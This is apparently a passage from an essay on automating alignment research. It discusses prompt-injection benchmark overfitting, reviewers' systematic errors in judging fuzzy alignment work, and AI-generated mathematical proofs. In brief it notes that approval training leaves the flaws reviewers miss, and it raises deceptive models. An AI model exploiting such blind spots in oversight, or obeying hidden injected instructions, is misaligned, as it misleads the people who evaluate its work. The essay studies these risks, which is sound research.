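Deciding what to measure can determine whether the agents' work is useful. In one test, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents improve performance on a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it made the model worse.

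Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research has no adequate score. They call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether the result is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell, for example, whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down the rule. Others are hard because people make systematic errors when judging the results.

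One such task is deciding how far a test on a safe model tells us about a dangerous one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each favour the conclusion that a model is safe by 2 to 1, and we began with even odds. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one doubtful assumption, and together are worth no more than a single paper, the chance is still 33%. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give an example of the same kind.)

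They expect agents to make this problem worse. Copies of a model have the same weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. More research means more evidence to combine and less time to check each piece. In most sciences, later work gradually corrects such errors, but a mistaken assessment in alignment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

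The argument by Bowkis and colleagues gives little support to the genius-insight account. They explicitly set aside the case where nobody finds a solution and focus on research that looks convincing but is wrong. Their argument is about people's ability to recognise good ideas, whoever has them.

Higher volume may still help less if reviewers often misjudge which work is good. Suppose agents write 1,000 threat models, of which 10 are good, and reviewers accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. They accept 206 threat models, of which 8, or about 4%, are good. If agents write ten times as many, reviewers have ten times as much to read, and still only about 4% of what they accept is good. If 1% of training methods were also good, and a reliable benchmark accepted 99% of the good ones and only 1% of the bad, about half of the accepted methods would be good.

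Bowkis and colleagues' case is itself mostly conceptual, and they present it as a risk. Agents may learn to do hard-to-supervise work by practising on easier tasks, or by helping people judge one small part of an argument at a time. Bowkis and colleagues discuss both approaches and think neither is ready. If either works, agents could automate conceptual research soon after empirical research.

### Old problems in mathematics and computer science

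Recent results in mathematics and theoretical computer science are more direct evidence against the view that insight needs rare people. One concerns minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using the set of links with the lowest total weight. Computer scientists had an algorithm whose running time was very nearly proportional to the size of the network, and another whose running time was exactly proportional but which relied on random choices. For decades they wanted an algorithm that achieved exactly proportional time without randomness.

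Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such an algorithm in November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three then verified and simplified the result. Aaronson's wife had spent about two years on the same problem.

On the day that paper came out, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large matrix is easy to compute, and Valiant conjectured that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c, and OpenAI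 proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n.

OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture, about four hours apart, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, the research programme that mathematicians had built to attack this question. In *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a report for the Czech site Root.cz, miho describes the proofs as independent.

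If the two proofs are independent, the result would have arrived only hours later without Anthropic's. The gap between the discoveries could be longer, since a company with a finished proof may hurry to release it when a rival publishes. The two companies' models were probably also trained on mostly the same papers, which makes them less independent than two mathematicians who have never met.

Experts do not seem to have been close to some of these results. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen showed that about n^2.81 are enough. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has proved that ω is exactly 9/4. He had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2,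 and he had not expected proving that it was above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in theoretical computer science.

Within weeks, AI systems have supplied several ideas on these questions that many able people had failed to find for decades. The genius-insight account would treat such ideas as rare because so many people had missed them, but customers can pay to use some of the same models. So the necessary insight doesn't have to come from a rare human.

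That doesn't quite establish the volume account, because the models may succeed either by trying far more approaches than people can or because each of them is now an exceptional researcher. In the second case, the genius-insight account was right about human mathematicians, but exceptional researchers can now be copied. An exceptional person with a 20% chance per year of answering a question would need about five years on average, while ten copies working independently would need about six months. The two explanations have similar consequences for someone deciding how much computing power to buy, but very different ones for someone deciding whether to hire more researchers of ordinary ability.

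Similar changes may be under way in less famous work. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the first version of the algorithm and a related hardness result in *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on network routing, and people then simplified both. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026), which several language models helped to write, reports that a rival group posted closely matching results, using different techniques, while the paper was still in preparation. Two papers can't establish a trend, but they are what we would expect if AI assistance shortens delays on well-defined problems.

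All of these systems answered questions that people had already asked. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) describes another example. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that for a certain kind of formula with many yes-or-no inputs, at least one input must have a substantial effect on the output. This mattered because they had shown that it would rule out large quantum speed-ups for a broad class of problems. AI proved the conjecture 17 years later, but they had found the question and worked out why it mattered. Many alignment concepts consist mostly of finding a question and working out why it matters.

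### Rare ideas and ideas that are hard to check

How rare an idea is doesn't determine how hard it is to check. The proof that VP ≠ VNP took 47 years to find, but a computer can check it step by step. A warning that a certain training method will produce deceptive models might occur to many people in an afternoon, but they could argue for years about whether it was right.

Following Carlsmith, the sample sorts results by how people can check them, so any gap between concepts and techniques is also a gap between results that are hard to check and those that are easier. Difficulty of checking could lengthen delays even if many people had the ideas. People who can't show that an idea is right may never publish it, and if they do, nobody may take it up.

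If good concepts are rare, a thorough search of old drafts and messages should turn up few earlier versions of them, but if they are common and hard to recognise, it should turn up many that came to nothing. The case histories slightly favour the second explanation, since instrumental convergence and inner misalignment were both in print years before their best-known versions. But this evidence is weak, because the early versions came from a small circle of people and most of the techniques had loose precursors too.

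Logical induction is a partial exception, because its theorems are easy to check but it has the longest estimated delay in the sample. If any of the ten results supports the rare-insight explanation, it is probably this one. Recent AI systems also seem best able to produce this kind of result, provided that someone first asks for it.

The evidence about AI systems is also biased towards tasks that are easy to judge. Aaronson's *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) claims that AI systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks "well-defined enough to judge". On other tasks, we may not notice when they do well. If an AI system produced a threat model as useful as instrumental convergence, researchers might need years to recognise its value, as they did with instrumental convergence itself. The lack of a famous alignment concept from an AI system is therefore only weak evidence that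 such systems can't produce one.

An experiment could separately measure how rarely attempts produce a concept and how well experts recognize its value. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project that is newer than their training data, then comparing how the agents continue the project with what people did. Researchers could do this for a recent alignment concept, leaving out any notes that give it away, and vary the number of attempts from ten to ten thousand. They would first count how many attempts contained the concept, which is fairly easy for someone who already knows it. They would then ask experts who don't know the concept to pick the most valuable proposals.

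If the concept hardly ever appeared even in ten thousand attempts, it would be rare, at least for that model. If it appeared often and the experts passed over it, hiring more people or running more agents to produce ideas would help little until someone improved the judging. Finding good judges might be the hardest part, because most people qualified to recognise an important new alignment concept would already have heard of it.
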